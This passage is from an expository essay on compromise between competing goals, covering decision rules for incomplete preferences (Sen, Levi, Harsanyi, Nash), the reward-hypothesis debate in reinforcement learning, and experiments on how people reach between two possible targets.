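With the earlier numbers, the third site was worth 12 and visiting both good sources was worth 11. If the good sources are 15 units apart instead of 5, visiting both is worth only 20 − 19 = 1.

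The inequality leaves out the option of visiting only the first good source, which supplies 10 and is 4 units away. This option is worth 6, making it the best alternative to the third site. The third site is still worth twice as much, and it would remain the best choice as long as it supplied more than 4 of each resource.

This gain is far larger than any that blending produced in Crabbe's simulations, but it comes from numbers chosen to illustrate the point. The example does not show how often animals or robots face such choices. Crabbe mentions one possible case in nature, blue herons that feed in poorer places during years when hawks attack often.

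He generalised the idea into the compromise behaviour hypothesis, that the more abstract a choice is, the more useful compromise should be. Compromise should therefore help an agent more in choosing what to do, such as which site to visit, than in choosing each movement. One reason he gave is that a compromise between movements usually resembles the movements it replaces, whereas a compromise between plans can be completely different from either plan. Another is that in complicated environments the best movements are too difficult to calculate.

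Once the agent has chosen a site, its exact route there should make little difference. Suppose the third site is 20 units away and its food and water are 2 units apart, one on each side of the agent's line of approach. Walking straight to the food and then to the water takes 22.02 units. An agent that heads for the middle of the site, and turns towards the food only when it is 5 units away, walks 22.10 units. This route is less than 0.5 per cent longer, although the agent can ignore the exact layout for most of the journey.

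Crabbe proposed to begin testing the hypothesis with this two-resource problem. His 2011 chapter *Compromise strategies for action selection*, which has the same title as his 2007 paper, reports experiments in which the best compromise again had "a surprisingly small benefit". In the chapter, the claim about more abstract choices is still only a hypothesis. Bryson's and Humphrys's comparisons don't settle it either, because neither changed the level at which the agent compromised while keeping everything else the same.

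Crabbe's results with the danger also suggest that whether an agent is choosing between movements or between plans may not matter most. Skirt differs from max-goal only in how it chooses its movements, yet it did 29 per cent better. A choice between sites can make very little difference when the good sources are only 5 units apart. The gain depends on how much better the compromise is than the next best option. That difference may often be larger for plans than for movements, but it can also be large for movements, as with a detour around a cliff.

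## Goals with no fixed rate of exchange

Crabbe's simulated agent valued both of its goals on a single scale. People often have goals that they can't compare this way. Suppose a violinist must choose one of three jobs. She wants to play music at the highest level and to live near her family, and she scores each job on each goal.

| Job | Music | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestra abroad | 10 | 0 |
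| Office in her home town | 0 | 10 |
| Teaching in a city between the two | 4 | 4 |

Each score measures how much she values the job for that goal alone, and a 50% chance of a 10 counts as much as a certain 5. But she cannot say how much music would make up for a given loss of time with her family. So she has no single utility function to maximise, and it is unclear whether she can reasonably take the teaching job.

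### Unranked options are not equal options

The violinist has no preference between the orchestra and the office, but she may not value them equally. Suppose the office offers her shorter hours, which raises its family score from 10 to 11. If she had valued the two jobs equally, she would now prefer the office. But she may be just as torn as before, even though she prefers the improved office job to the original one, in which case her preferences are incomplete.

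The same thing happens in trivial choices. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe someone who has no preference between bowling and a picnic, and still has none after the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents. They see nothing irrational in this, and add that a complete ranking would have to cover infinitely many possible outcomes, while a person can perform only finitely many computations in a lifetime. Standard decision theory nevertheless requires complete preferences, and it has no rules for how agents who lack them should choose.

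The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that such options can be compared, because two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument starts from the fact that Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. Chang argues that one small improvement cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. If neither is better and they are not equal, they stand in some other relation. Critics reply that arguments built from many small steps are unreliable, since similar reasoning would show that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains we remove.

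Bales and colleagues treat parity and incomparability as the same thing for their purposes, but Chang uses parity to help explain how a person can choose when her reasons don't settle the matter. She can commit herself to one option, and the commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. The violinist could decide to be someone whose life centres on music. But she can't tell from the existence of parity whether the teaching job is on a par with the other two or worse.

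### Sen's rule and Levi's rule

Amartya Sen has proposed a rule that does not require a complete ranking. An agent may choose any maximal option, meaning one that is not worse than any other available option. An optimal option, by contrast, must be at least as good as every other. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen argues that sound reasoning can end with a maximal option that is not optimal. He illustrates this with Buridan's donkey. If the donkey cannot rank two haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal. Starving is not maximal because it is worse than eating either haystack.

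Suppose the violinist prefers one job to another only if the first dominates the second. The teaching job is then maximal, because the orchestra is worse for family and the office is worse for music. So Sen's rule permits choosing it.

On this assumption, the rule would also permit a job that scored 0.1 for each goal, which is nearly worthless for both. A defender of Sen can answer that she probably has some preferences that go beyond dominance. She might be sure, for example, that music deserves between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight, and prefer one job to another whenever its weighted total is higher throughout that range. The orchestra and the office then always total at least 3, so she prefers both to a job that scores 2 for each goal. The rule still permits the teaching job, because each of the others totals less than 4 at one end of the range. If she narrowed the range to between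 45 and 55 per cent, the orchestra and the office would always total at least 4.5, and the rule would exclude the teaching job. Sen's rule therefore permits this compromise only if she is unsure enough about the weights.

The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a stricter rule in *Hard Choices* (1986), a book about decisions people must make before they resolve a conflict of values. His rule lets an agent choose an option only if it is best under at least one weighting she regards as permissible. The table shows the weighted totals for the violinist's jobs and for a better teaching job that scores 6 for each goal.

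| Weight on music | Orchestra | Office | Teaching (4, 4) | Teaching (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The original teaching job totals 4 whatever the weights. One of the goals must have at least half the weight, and the job that is best for that goal then totals at least 5. The original teaching job therefore never comes first, so Levi forbids it. The better teaching job comes first, or ties for first, when the weight on music is between 0.4 and 0.6, so Levi permits it along with the other two jobs.

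The two rules disagree because Sen's compares options in pairs. Neither the orchestra nor the office beats the original teaching job under every weighting from 0.3 to 0.7, but under every weighting at least one of them does. (Levi's rule would therefore permit the teaching job if either of the other jobs were unavailable.)

The rule also covers uncertainty about probabilities. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* gives the general form, in which an option is admissible if it maximises expected utility for some permissible pair of a probability function and a utility function.

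Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, applies the rule to two allies, Tony and George, who must agree on what to do about the Iraq War. Tony wants to "cut and run" and George to "stay the course". Both rank a phased withdrawal second. They agree on how good each consequence would be but not on how likely it is. Levi gives each man's favourite option a value of 1 and his least favourite a value of 0. If the phased withdrawal is worth less than 0.5 to both, Levi calls it "second worst" and forbids it. If it is worth at least 0.5 to both, he calls it "second best" and permits it. On this scale, the violinist's original teaching job scores 0.4 on each goal, and the better teaching job scores 0.6.

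Levi claims that his rule forbids an intermediate option exactly when it is worth less than 0.5 to both parties. This is true when the option is worth the same to both, but not in general. An option worth 0.7 to one and 0.2 to the other isn't second worst by his definition, but the rule still forbids it because it is not best under any weighting. With equal weights it totals 0.45 while the other options each total 0.5, and with unequal weights it falls further behind the better of them. The rule allows an intermediate option exactly when its two values add up to at least 1.

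Levi's verdict on the better teaching job also depends on which weightings are permissible. If the violinist could give all the weight to music or all of it to family, but nothing in between, that job would never come first either. Levi therefore requires that whenever two weightings are permissible, every weighting between them is too. He defends a similar requirement for probabilities as a way of keeping an open mind. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish accept his basic rule but not this requirement, so, as Levi reports, they think a second-best option is only sometimes admissible.

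Levi regards Sen's rule as too weak to be a standard of rational choice. Akshath Jitendranath agrees in *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) that being maximal doesn't justify a choice when preferences are incomplete. In a master's thesis, *Hard Choices* (2016), Jitendranath had objected that Sen's rule could justify choosing by flipping a coin, which would put the decision outside the scope of rational agency. But this objection also counts against Levi's rule, which lets the violinist choose between the orchestra and the office in any way she likes. The better objection is that Sen's rule can permit an option that isn't best under any weighting the agent takes seriously.

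### Hiring a secretary

In *Hard Choices*, Levi describes an office manager who needs a secretary good at both typing and shorthand. Of the three candidates, one is the best typist but the worst at shorthand, another is the reverse, and the last ranks second in both skills.

Suppose the specialists score 100 and 90 for typing, and 90 and 100 for shorthand, while the third candidate, who looks like an excellent all-rounder, scores 94 for both. Subtracting 90 from every score gives the same scores as the violinist's original three jobs. With equal weights, the specialists average 95 and the all-rounder 94. If one skill matters more, the specialist in that skill has an even larger lead. Levi's rule forbids the manager to hire the all-rounder, though it would permit it if she scored 96 for both.

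The manager therefore needs to know how far the all-rounder is above the worst candidate at each skill, not just that she came second at both. Test scores may not measure this well. If a secretary who scores 94 makes hardly any more mistakes than one who scores 100, the step from 90 to 94 could be worth more than half of the step from 90 to 100. The value of each skill would then be concave in the test score, and the all-rounder could pass Levi's test. To apply the rule, the manager must first decide how much each level of a skill is worth, even if he never decides how to trade one skill against the other.

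Some psychologists doubt that such trade-offs have any meaning. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, discuss a university choosing between two candidates for a lectureship. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite her work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. In their view, no common scale could show whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. If the selectors consider only these two candidates, they have to base their decision on either research or teaching.

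Under this approach, the selectors would never appoint a third candidate who came second at both, however close she was to the top. That seems too strict, because someone could be unsure whether teaching deserves 40 or 60 per cent of the weight and still be confident that it deserves some. Walasek and Brown's case is stronger as an account of how people choose, because they argue that models without a universal scale of value better explain some puzzling patterns in choice experiments.

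### Tossing a coin between the extremes

The violinist could also treat her goals evenly by tossing a coin between the orchestra and the office, which gives her an expected score of 5 for music and 5 for family. If she judges the toss by its expected scores, it dominates the original teaching job, so even Sen's rule forbids her to teach.

Whenever an option is not best under any weighting, some lottery over the other options has a higher expected score for every goal. Sen and Levi therefore disagree about such options only if the agent cannot use lotteries or has some reason not to judge lotteries by their expected scores.

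She may have such a reason. Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an action if, however the world turns out, its consequences are no worse than those of any alternative. The alternative to teaching is the orchestra if the coin lands heads and the office if it lands tails. She doesn't prefer either job to teaching, so the principle permits her to teach.

Bales and colleagues use Competitiveness to argue against prospectism, a theory developed by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Prospectism permits an action only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences. If the violinist can fill her gaps only with weighted sums, the toss totals 5 and the teaching job totals 4 whichever weights she uses, so prospectism forbids her to teach.

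Which principle is more convincing seems to depend on whether she will choose again. If she were deciding where to spend each summer, she could alternate between the extremes and average 5 for each goal, which is better for both goals than always choosing the middle. In a single choice of job, no outcome gives her 5 and 5, and a person who can't rank the three jobs has less reason to care about an average of two of them.

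The same difficulty arises for a rule that maximises the lower of the two scores. The teaching job's lower score is 4 and each of the other jobs' is 0, so the rule selects teaching. But the violinist could apply the rule to the coin toss in two ways. If she averages each score over the toss before taking the lower one, the toss gets 5 and beats teaching. If she takes each job's lower score before averaging, the toss gets 0 and loses.

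This rule also assumes that a 4 for music and a 4 for family are equally good. If one job scores 8 for music and 3 for family, and another scores 4 for both, the rule selects the second. If she had measured family on a scale with twice as many points, the first job would score 8 and 6, the second would score 4 and 8, and the rule would select the first. So the rule avoids weights, but it still requires a common scale for the two goals.

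### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a society should combine the preferences of its members. If we replace the people with goals, the theorem becomes an argument that every rational agent with several goals maximizes a weighted sum of them.

The argument assumes that each goal ranks lotteries by their expected scores, and that the agent's overall preferences maximise expected utility, which requires them to be complete. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same expected score for every goal.

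To see how the weighted sum follows, let a job that scores 0 for both goals have a utility of 0, and let the orchestra and the office have utilities of 10a and 10b, where a and b are positive. A coin toss between a perfect job, which scores 10 for both goals, and the job that scores 0 for both has expected scores of 5 and 5. A toss between the orchestra and the office has the same expected scores, so the violinist must be indifferent between the two tosses. The perfect job therefore has a utility of 10a + 10b.

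The teaching job scores 4 and 4. A 40 per cent chance of the perfect job and a 60 per cent chance of the worthless one has the same expected scores. The utility of teaching is therefore 0.4 × (10a + 10b), or 4a + 4b. But the larger of 10a and 10b is always at least 5a + 5b, so either the orchestra or the office must be better than teaching. Similar comparisons show that a job with scores of x and y has a utility of ax + by.

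The assumption about lotteries with equal expected scores is stronger than it looks, because it prevents the violinist from caring about how her goals combine, as someone who wants a pair of shoes does. She might want some music and some family, and so prefer a guaranteed 5 on each to a coin toss between the extremes. A defender of Harsanyi can say that balance is then a third goal. Suppose that teaching scores 10 for balance, the other jobs score 0 for it, and each goal has a weight of 1. Teaching now totals 18 and the others total 10. The theorem therefore rules out the teaching job only if the violinist has listed everything she cares about. But if she may add a goal whenever a choice looks bad, the theorem rules out little.

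She can also reject completeness. If she keeps the other assumptions, she has a set of weighted sums instead of one, and prefers one lottery to another when it scores higher on every sum. This brings her back to Sen's and Levi's rules. Levi uses a similar argument in the case of Tony and George. He requires every permissible ranking to preserve the comparisons on which the two men agree, including comparisons between lotteries, and infers that each such ranking must follow a weighted average of their expected utilities.

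Peter Diamond, another economist, objected to Harsanyi's original theorem in 1967 on grounds of fairness. If two people need a good that only one can have, a coin toss may be better than giving it to either outright. But expected utility theory implies that a toss can't be better than both its outcomes. Harsanyi had societies in mind, and the objection is much weaker when the theorem is applied to a single agent's goals, because a goal has no claim to a fair chance, as a person may.

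Even if we accept all the assumptions, the theorem does not tell us what a and b are. It implies that a person ought to be able to say how much music is worth to her in terms of family, but it does not help her work this out if she can't.

### Money pumps

Another common argument for complete preferences is that an agent without them could lose money through a series of exchanges. Suppose the violinist holds the improved office job, which scores 0 and 11. She has no preference between it and the orchestra, so she may swap. She also has no preference between the orchestra and the original office job, so she may swap again, which leaves her with a job she likes less than the one she started with. If she then pays a small sum to return to the improved office job, someone could repeat the exchanges with her and collect the payment each time. Bales and colleagues describe a cycle of this kind,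 known as a money pump.

Each of the first two swaps is reasonable under some weights, but no single set of weights justifies both. The orchestra is at least as good as the improved office job only if music has at least 11/21 of the weight (about 52 per cent). The original office job is at least as good as the orchestra only if music has at most half. So the violinist can protect herself by remembering that she gave up the improved job, and refusing the original one later.

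Bales and colleagues mention two such remedies. An agent could make a plan and stick to it, as Bratman's account of intention might suggest, or she could take her past decisions into account. Johan Gustafsson rejects such remedies in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) because he thinks that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open. On his view, if the violinist now has the orchestra job and may swap it for the original office job, it shouldn't matter how she got the orchestra job. A defender of planning can reply, as Bratman argues, that later plans depend on earlier decisions.

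Incomplete preferences also permit these swaps without requiring them. Someone whose preferences run in a circle wants to make each swap and will keep paying unless she stops herself, while the violinist can decline. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as they satisfy a weaker condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. This condition rules out any chain of options in which each is at least as good as the next but the last is better than the first. The violinist's preferences satisfy it because she does not regard the orchestra as at least as good as either office job.

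Even a successful money pump would not show that she needs a weighted sum. If she ranked all jobs by the lower of their two scores, her ranking would be complete, with no gaps for these exchanges to exploit, and she would choose to teach. An argument against the teaching job needs Harsanyi's assumption about lotteries or something like it.

### Bargaining between goals

A different approach treats the violinist's goals as two people negotiating over which job she should take. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains, measuring each party's gain from what it would get without an agreement.

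Suppose that without an agreement she takes no job and scores 0 for both goals. The product of the two scores is 0 for the orchestra, 0 for the office and 4 × 4 = 16 for teaching, so she should teach.

The answer changes if she can toss a coin. A lottery that gives her the orchestra with probability p has expected scores of 10p and 10(1 − p). Their product, 100p(1 − p), reaches its maximum of 25 when p is one half. An even toss beats the original teaching job but not the better one, whose product is 36. Combining the better teaching job with a chance of one of the extremes lowers the product. For example, a 10 per cent chance of the orchestra and a 90 per cent chance of teaching has expected scores of 6.4 and 5.4 and a product of about 34.6.

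The table compares the rules, using expected scores for the even toss. For Sen and Levi, the weight on music may be anything from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Rule | Teaching (4, 4), no toss | Teaching (4, 4), toss available | Teaching (6, 6), toss available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen | Any job | Orchestra, office or toss | Any job |
| Levi | Orchestra or office | Orchestra, office or toss | Any job |
| Highest lower score | Teaching | Toss | Teaching |
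| Nash | Teaching | Toss | Teaching |

No rule in the table selects the original teaching job once the toss is available. Nash's argument for his rule assumes that the parties can agree on lotteries, so it supports the toss more directly than it supports teaching.

Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The solution should be efficient, treat the parties alike when their situations are alike, stay the same when the parties lose an option they would not have chosen, and not depend on the units in which either party measures its gains. The last condition makes the rule attractive for goals with no fixed rate of exchange. If the violinist multiplied every music score by ten, every product would be ten times as large, so the ranking would stay the same.

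The rule would help the donor who was unsure whether animal welfare or human welfare mattered more. When she multiplied the animal scores by three, the sanctuary overtook the disease project in expected score. But with a fallback of doing nothing, the disease project has the largest product either way. Its product is 7 × 7 = 49 with the original scores and 7 × 21 = 147 with the tripled ones, while the clinic and the sanctuary both have a product of 0. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have studied bargaining between moral theories in more detail. They found that bargaining is less prone than expected scores to giving an unlikely theory control of the decision because the stakes are enormous under that theory. Overall, though, they tentatively preferred expected scores.

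The main difficulty is choosing the fallback, which is the outcome if no agreement is reached. When two people bargain, their situation determines what they get if they walk away, but the violinist has to decide for herself what counts as no agreement between her goals. If the fallback is a coin toss between the extremes, both goals start at 5, so the original teaching job would be a loss for both and the better one a gain for both. If the fallback is to stay in her home town and work at the office, any other job on the list is a loss for family, and she should stay. Bargaining removes the need to choose weights, but the choice of fallback can influence the result just as much.

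### Whether one reward is enough

Researchers in reinforcement learning also disagree about whether an agent needs more than one reward. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a single numerical reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that maximised its food supply, for example, would need to perceive its surroundings, remember where it had buried its nuts and deal with rival squirrels.

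Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that agents with conflicting objectives should receive a separate reward for each one. If a designer combines the rewards in a weighted sum, no choice of weights will lead an agent to an option like the original teaching job, even if the agent's users would prefer that option. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt more easily when its users change their priorities. Vamplew and colleagues also worried about safety, because an agent that maximises one number may do great damage to anything that number leaves out.

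But a single reward does not have to be a weighted sum. A designer could give a reward at the end of a task equal to the lower of the two total scores. Given the violinist's options, an agent that maximised this reward would teach. However, no single reward attached to outcomes could make an agent prefer the coin toss to both the orchestra and the office, because the expected reward of the toss is the average of the other two. An agent that maximised the lower of its two expected scores would have this preference.

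In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out when a single reward can represent an agent's goals. The agent's preferences must satisfy the axioms of expected utility, including completeness, and a condition on how the agent values rewards over time. Someone who thinks an agent can reasonably have incomplete preferences will therefore reject the claim that one reward is always enough.

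More recent proposals keep the single number but make it more flexible. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton suggest combining several measurements into a reward that depends on what the user wants. For a user who wants to get fitter, the measurements might include heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the system could adjust the combination in response to feedback. The insect-inspired controller from 2026 also adjusts how it combines its modules. This flexibility answers part of Vamplew's objection, since users can change their priorities. But a system that always adds up weighted scores will still never choose the original teaching job over both the orchestra and the office, however often the weights change.

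## How people and animals move between two targets

A person may reach between two targets for either of two reasons. Her brain may have prepared a movement to each target and averaged the two, in which case she might aim between the targets even when this doesn't help her. Or she may have planned a single movement that keeps both targets within reach until she learns which one she needs. Researchers call the first account motor averaging and the second performance optimisation.

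A path through the middle often fits both accounts, because the middle is the average of the two directions and may also be the best place to be. Experimenters therefore change the task so that the accounts predict different movements.

### Reaching before the target is known

Much of the evidence comes from tasks in which people must start moving before they know where to go. In 2010, Craig Chapman and colleagues showed people several possible targets and marked the real one only after the hand had started moving. *Motor planning under uncertainty* (Alhussein and Smith, 2021) reports that the hand at first headed for the midpoint between the possible targets, which Chapman's group took as evidence of averaging.

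These tasks leave little time to think. In one version, described in *Three-dimensional reach trajectories as a probe of real-time decision-making*, 24 people saw up to four possible targets on a touchscreen. They had to start reaching within 325 milliseconds of a beep and touch the real target within another 425 milliseconds.

Alhussein and Smith point out that the result also fits optimisation. A hand that starts towards the midpoint needs only a moderate correction, whichever target is real. The task therefore shows that people take several targets into account, but not how they combine them.

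### When aiming between the targets helps

In *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, Wong and Haith (2017) placed two possible targets 20 cm from the hand, 15 to 60 degrees apart, and revealed the real one after the hand had moved 4 cm. The table shows how sharply a hand moving in a straight line would then have to turn. The row for 90 degrees is added for comparison.

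| Angle between targets | Turn after aiming midway | Turn after aiming at the wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 19° | 37° |
| 60° | 37° | 71° |
| 90° | 54° | 101° |

Suppose a person starts reaching before she knows which of two targets is the real one, and her hand can turn by up to 40 degrees in the time left after she finds out. If the targets are 30 degrees apart, she can aim at either one or midway between them and still hit the real one. At 60 degrees, aiming midway always succeeds, while aiming at one target succeeds only half the time. At 90 degrees, aiming midway always fails, so she should pick one target and aim at it. A faster hand has less time to turn. If it can turn by only 20 degrees, she should already pick one when the targets are 60 degrees apart.

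Optimisation therefore predicts fewer intermediate reaches when the targets are far apart or the hand moves fast. But the effect of distance is weak evidence for optimisation, because averaging can also explain it. In some models of the brain, neurons excite each other if they represent similar directions and inhibit each other if they represent very different ones. As a result, plans for nearby targets merge, while plans for distant targets compete until one suppresses the other.

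In *Hedging Your Bets*, Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015) made intermediate reaches useless without moving the targets apart. They showed each participant one target, 8 cm from the hand, and played four tones half a second apart. The participant had to start reaching on the fourth tone. In 30 per cent of trials, the target jumped to a new place 150 to 550 milliseconds before that tone.

When the target jumped by 45 degrees, the direction of the reach changed gradually with the time since the jump. One typical participant aimed at the old position if she started within 200 milliseconds of the jump, at the new position if she started after 350 milliseconds, and between the two at intermediate times. When the target jumped by 135 degrees, she switched abruptly from the old position to the new one.

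The researchers then added virtual barriers that left only a channel 1 cm wide to each target. Anyone who touched a barrier heard an unpleasant noise and scored nothing on that trial. The eight participants now switched abruptly even after jumps of 45 degrees. The angle between the old and new target positions was the same as before, so an overlap between the two plans can't explain the change.

A defender of averaging could say that people average automatically but can suppress it when it loses them points. Haith and colleagues reply that if people can suppress averaging so easily, it is hard to see why they would ever allow it. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that suppression takes little effort. The participants had practised with the barriers beforehand and may have needed that practice to suppress averaging.

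The researchers' model of optimal movement also wrongly predicted that people would fully correct for large jumps sooner than for small ones. People took about the same time for both. The researchers could reproduce this result by increasing the model's penalty for missing the original target, but they added that assumption after seeing the data.

Alhussein and Smith also object that the target jumped before the hand moved, so participants may have known where it was by the time they started reaching. The intermediate reaches could then be partial corrections to an old plan instead of plans made under uncertainty. If so, the experiment shows that people correct their plans flexibly, but not how they plan when they don't know which target is real.

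### Slow reaches and fast reaches

Changing the speed of the reach avoids this problem, because the real target stays hidden until the hand is moving. Wong and Haith had 16 people reach slowly in some blocks of trials (about 0.61 seconds) and quickly in others (about 0.33 seconds). Speed should make no difference under the usual averaging account, but people aimed between the targets much more often when they moved slowly.

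The table groups the reaches by the hand's speed when the real target appeared. A reach succeeded if it hit the real target at an acceptable speed.

| Speed of hand | Success when aiming between | Success when aiming at one target | Share of reaches aimed between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20–0.30 m/s | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| 0.40–0.50 m/s | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |

Aiming at one target is a guess, so it succeeded a little less than half the time at either speed. Compared with guessing, aiming between the targets worked much better at the lower speed and worse at the higher one. People mostly chose whichever strategy worked better.

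Wong and Haith also tested whether people average automatically at first and then correct themselves if they have time. In the first experiment, people usually saw the targets for about 0.7 seconds before the signal to move. In a second, ten other people had to start within 0.4 seconds of seeing the targets. This group aimed between the targets in 21 per cent of slow trials and 3 per cent of fast ones, which was no more often than in the first experiment. If people averaged automatically, having less time should have made them do so more often.

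According to Alhussein and Smith, however, the fast trials may have led people to pick a target before moving. That would be a sensible strategy, but we could learn little from it about how the brain plans an intermediate reach.

The results also don't show that people chose as well as they could. At the lower speed, someone who aimed between the targets in 75.6 per cent of trials and guessed in the rest would succeed about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent for someone who always aimed between them. At the higher speed, the same calculation gives 43.2 per cent, compared with 44.7. The losses may be smaller, because the figures combine different people and different target separations, and aiming between the targets may not have been better for everyone. But three of the 16 participants never aimed between them.

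To measure how far people fall short, researchers need to calculate the best action for each person. Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2016), in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, did this for a timing task with lopsided scoring, where the best moment to aim for depended on how variable a person's timing was. Over nine days and 2,250 trials, participants became less variable and scored more, but they kept aiming too riskily or too cautiously for their level of skill. The task had no competing targets, but it shows that people can improve with practice without learning the best plan.

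Differences in people's taste for risk could also explain some of the variation in how they reach for two targets. *Motor Plans under Uncertainty Reflect a Trade-Off between Maximizing Reward and Success* reports that whether people hedge or commit is related to how much they seek risk and reward. Someone who enjoys a gamble may get more utility from guessing even if she hits fewer targets, so an experimenter can't tell from the scores alone whether she has made a mistake.

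### Forces and obstacles

Other experiments let people aim between the targets and examine how they do it. In *Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization* (Nashed, Diamond and colleagues, 2017), people reached while holding an object. A robot pushed the object back towards the midline, and pushed harder the further the object moved to the side. People therefore learned to grip firmly when reaching for a target on either side and lightly when reaching straight ahead.

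When two side targets appeared and either could be the real one, people started straight ahead with a light grip. Averaging their plans for the two targets should have produced a firm grip, because both plans included one. Nashed and colleagues admit that people could have averaged two curved movements that both began straight ahead, which would also need only a light grip at first. Alhussein and Smith add that grip depends more on how variable a load is than on its average strength, and the study did not report how variable the loads were.

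Alhussein and Smith designed their own experiment so that the accounts predicted pushes in opposite directions. A robot handle pushed the hand sideways with a force proportional to the hand's speed. For half of the 16 participants, the handle pushed right during reaches to either side target and left during reaches to a middle target. The directions were reversed for the other half. After 500 practice trials, participants cancelled roughly three-quarters of the force by pushing back.

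The researchers then showed only the two side targets. A participant in the first half of the group had learned to push left for both, so an average of her plans would also push left. But a hand moving through the middle needed a push to the right. The researchers measured the force before anyone could react to the real target, and participants pushed in the direction that suited the middle path. On a scale from −1 for averaging to +1 for optimisation, the mean score was 0.77, which rose to 1.0 after correcting for hands not travelling exactly straight.

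People might instead average the paths to the two targets and then work out the forces for the resulting path. In an early experiment, Stewart and colleagues used a long obstacle that forced people to pass on its inner side, nearer the middle. When both targets were possible, people aimed away from the obstacle. This result fits both accounts, because the inward detour shifts the average path away from the obstacle, and a careful planner would also leave more room. Alhussein and Smith later tested the path-averaging account by placing an obstacle halfway to one target.

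Alhussein and Smith shortened the obstacle so that people reaching for the blocked target passed it on the outer side. The average of the two paths then shifted towards the obstacle, while a careful planner would still move away from it. The 26 participants moved away by 2.7 degrees on average. The optimisation model's predictions were typically off by about 2 degrees, and the averaging model's by about 13.

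However, the optimisation model in this experiment is itself an average of the headings that suit speed and safety. It assumes that people want to reach the real target quickly, which favours going straight ahead, and to clear the obstacle by a safe margin. A straight path clears it by 15 degrees. If a person normally leaves 20 degrees, she would shift by 5 degrees if she cared only about safety and by 0 if she cared only about speed. The model weights the two aims equally, so it predicts a shift of 2.5 degrees. The researchers did not derive this prediction by maximising anyone's expected score.

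The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people don't average the paths to the targets than that they optimise exactly. But it supports the view that people adapt their plans to the task, because those whose movements varied more from trial to trial kept further from the obstacle, as a good planner would.

We also can't infer from Alhussein and Smith's experiment how often people would choose to aim between targets. In pilot tests, some participants stopped making intermediate reaches after getting too many messages that they were too slow, so the researchers adjusted each person's time limits to keep them making these reaches.

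Brain recordings have not settled the matter either. In monkeys waiting to reach for one of two targets, earlier researchers found activity related to both targets in brain areas that prepare movements. But they could record only a few neurons at a time and had to combine many trials, so the monkeys might have planned for one target on some trials and the other on the rest. Alhussein and Smith cite a later study that recorded 100 to 160 neurons at once and found a plan for only one target on each trial. This casts doubt on parallel plans in that part of the brain, though they could exist elsewhere.

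### A weighted average of policies

Averaging and optimisation can also lead to the same movement. Suppose that each degree of error in the initial heading makes the later correction harder, so that the cost of the error grows with its square. If the targets are at headings a and b, and the chance that a is real is p, then the expected cost of heading h is proportional to

p(h − a)² + (1 − p)(h − b)²

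This is smallest when h = pa + (1 − p)b, the average of the two headings weighted by their probabilities. If the targets are 30 degrees to the right and left, and the right one has an 80 per cent chance of being real, the best heading is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 30 = 18 degrees to the right. In this case, a brain that averages plans with the correct weights also arrives at the best heading.

*Action planning and control under uncertainty emerge through a desirability-driven competition* reports that people's initial direction of movement shifted towards the more likely target, nearly linearly with its probability. The paper favours parallel plans as the explanation, but a single optimal plan could produce the same relationship.

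The average is no longer the best heading if a small error does no harm but a larger one means missing the target, as with the hand that could turn by only 30 degrees. The average can also fail when there is something dangerous in the middle, as it did for the robot that steered into a post.

*Dynamic Integration of Value Information into a Common Probability Currency* (Christopoulos and Schrater, 2015) presents a model in which a separate controller for each target computes a policy for moving the hand there from its current position. The movement at every moment is a weighted average of these policies, and the weights keep changing. Each controller also estimates a total penalty for following its policy, which includes penalties for effort and inaccuracy.

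The model then converts these costs into weights. If the costs for two targets are C₁ and C₂, and the targets are equally rewarding, the weight on the first policy is

e^(−C₁/λ) / (e^(−C₁/λ) + e^(−C₂/λ))

where a smaller λ makes the weights more sensitive to differences in cost. With λ equal to 1, two costs of 3 give weights of one half each. If the hand drifts a little and the costs become 2 and 4, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. The hand then moves mostly towards the cheaper target, which makes that target cheaper still. In this way, a hand that starts by averaging can end up committed to one target.

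If the targets differ in value, the model multiplies each weight by the chance that its target is the more rewarding one, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The researchers call the result "relative desirability".

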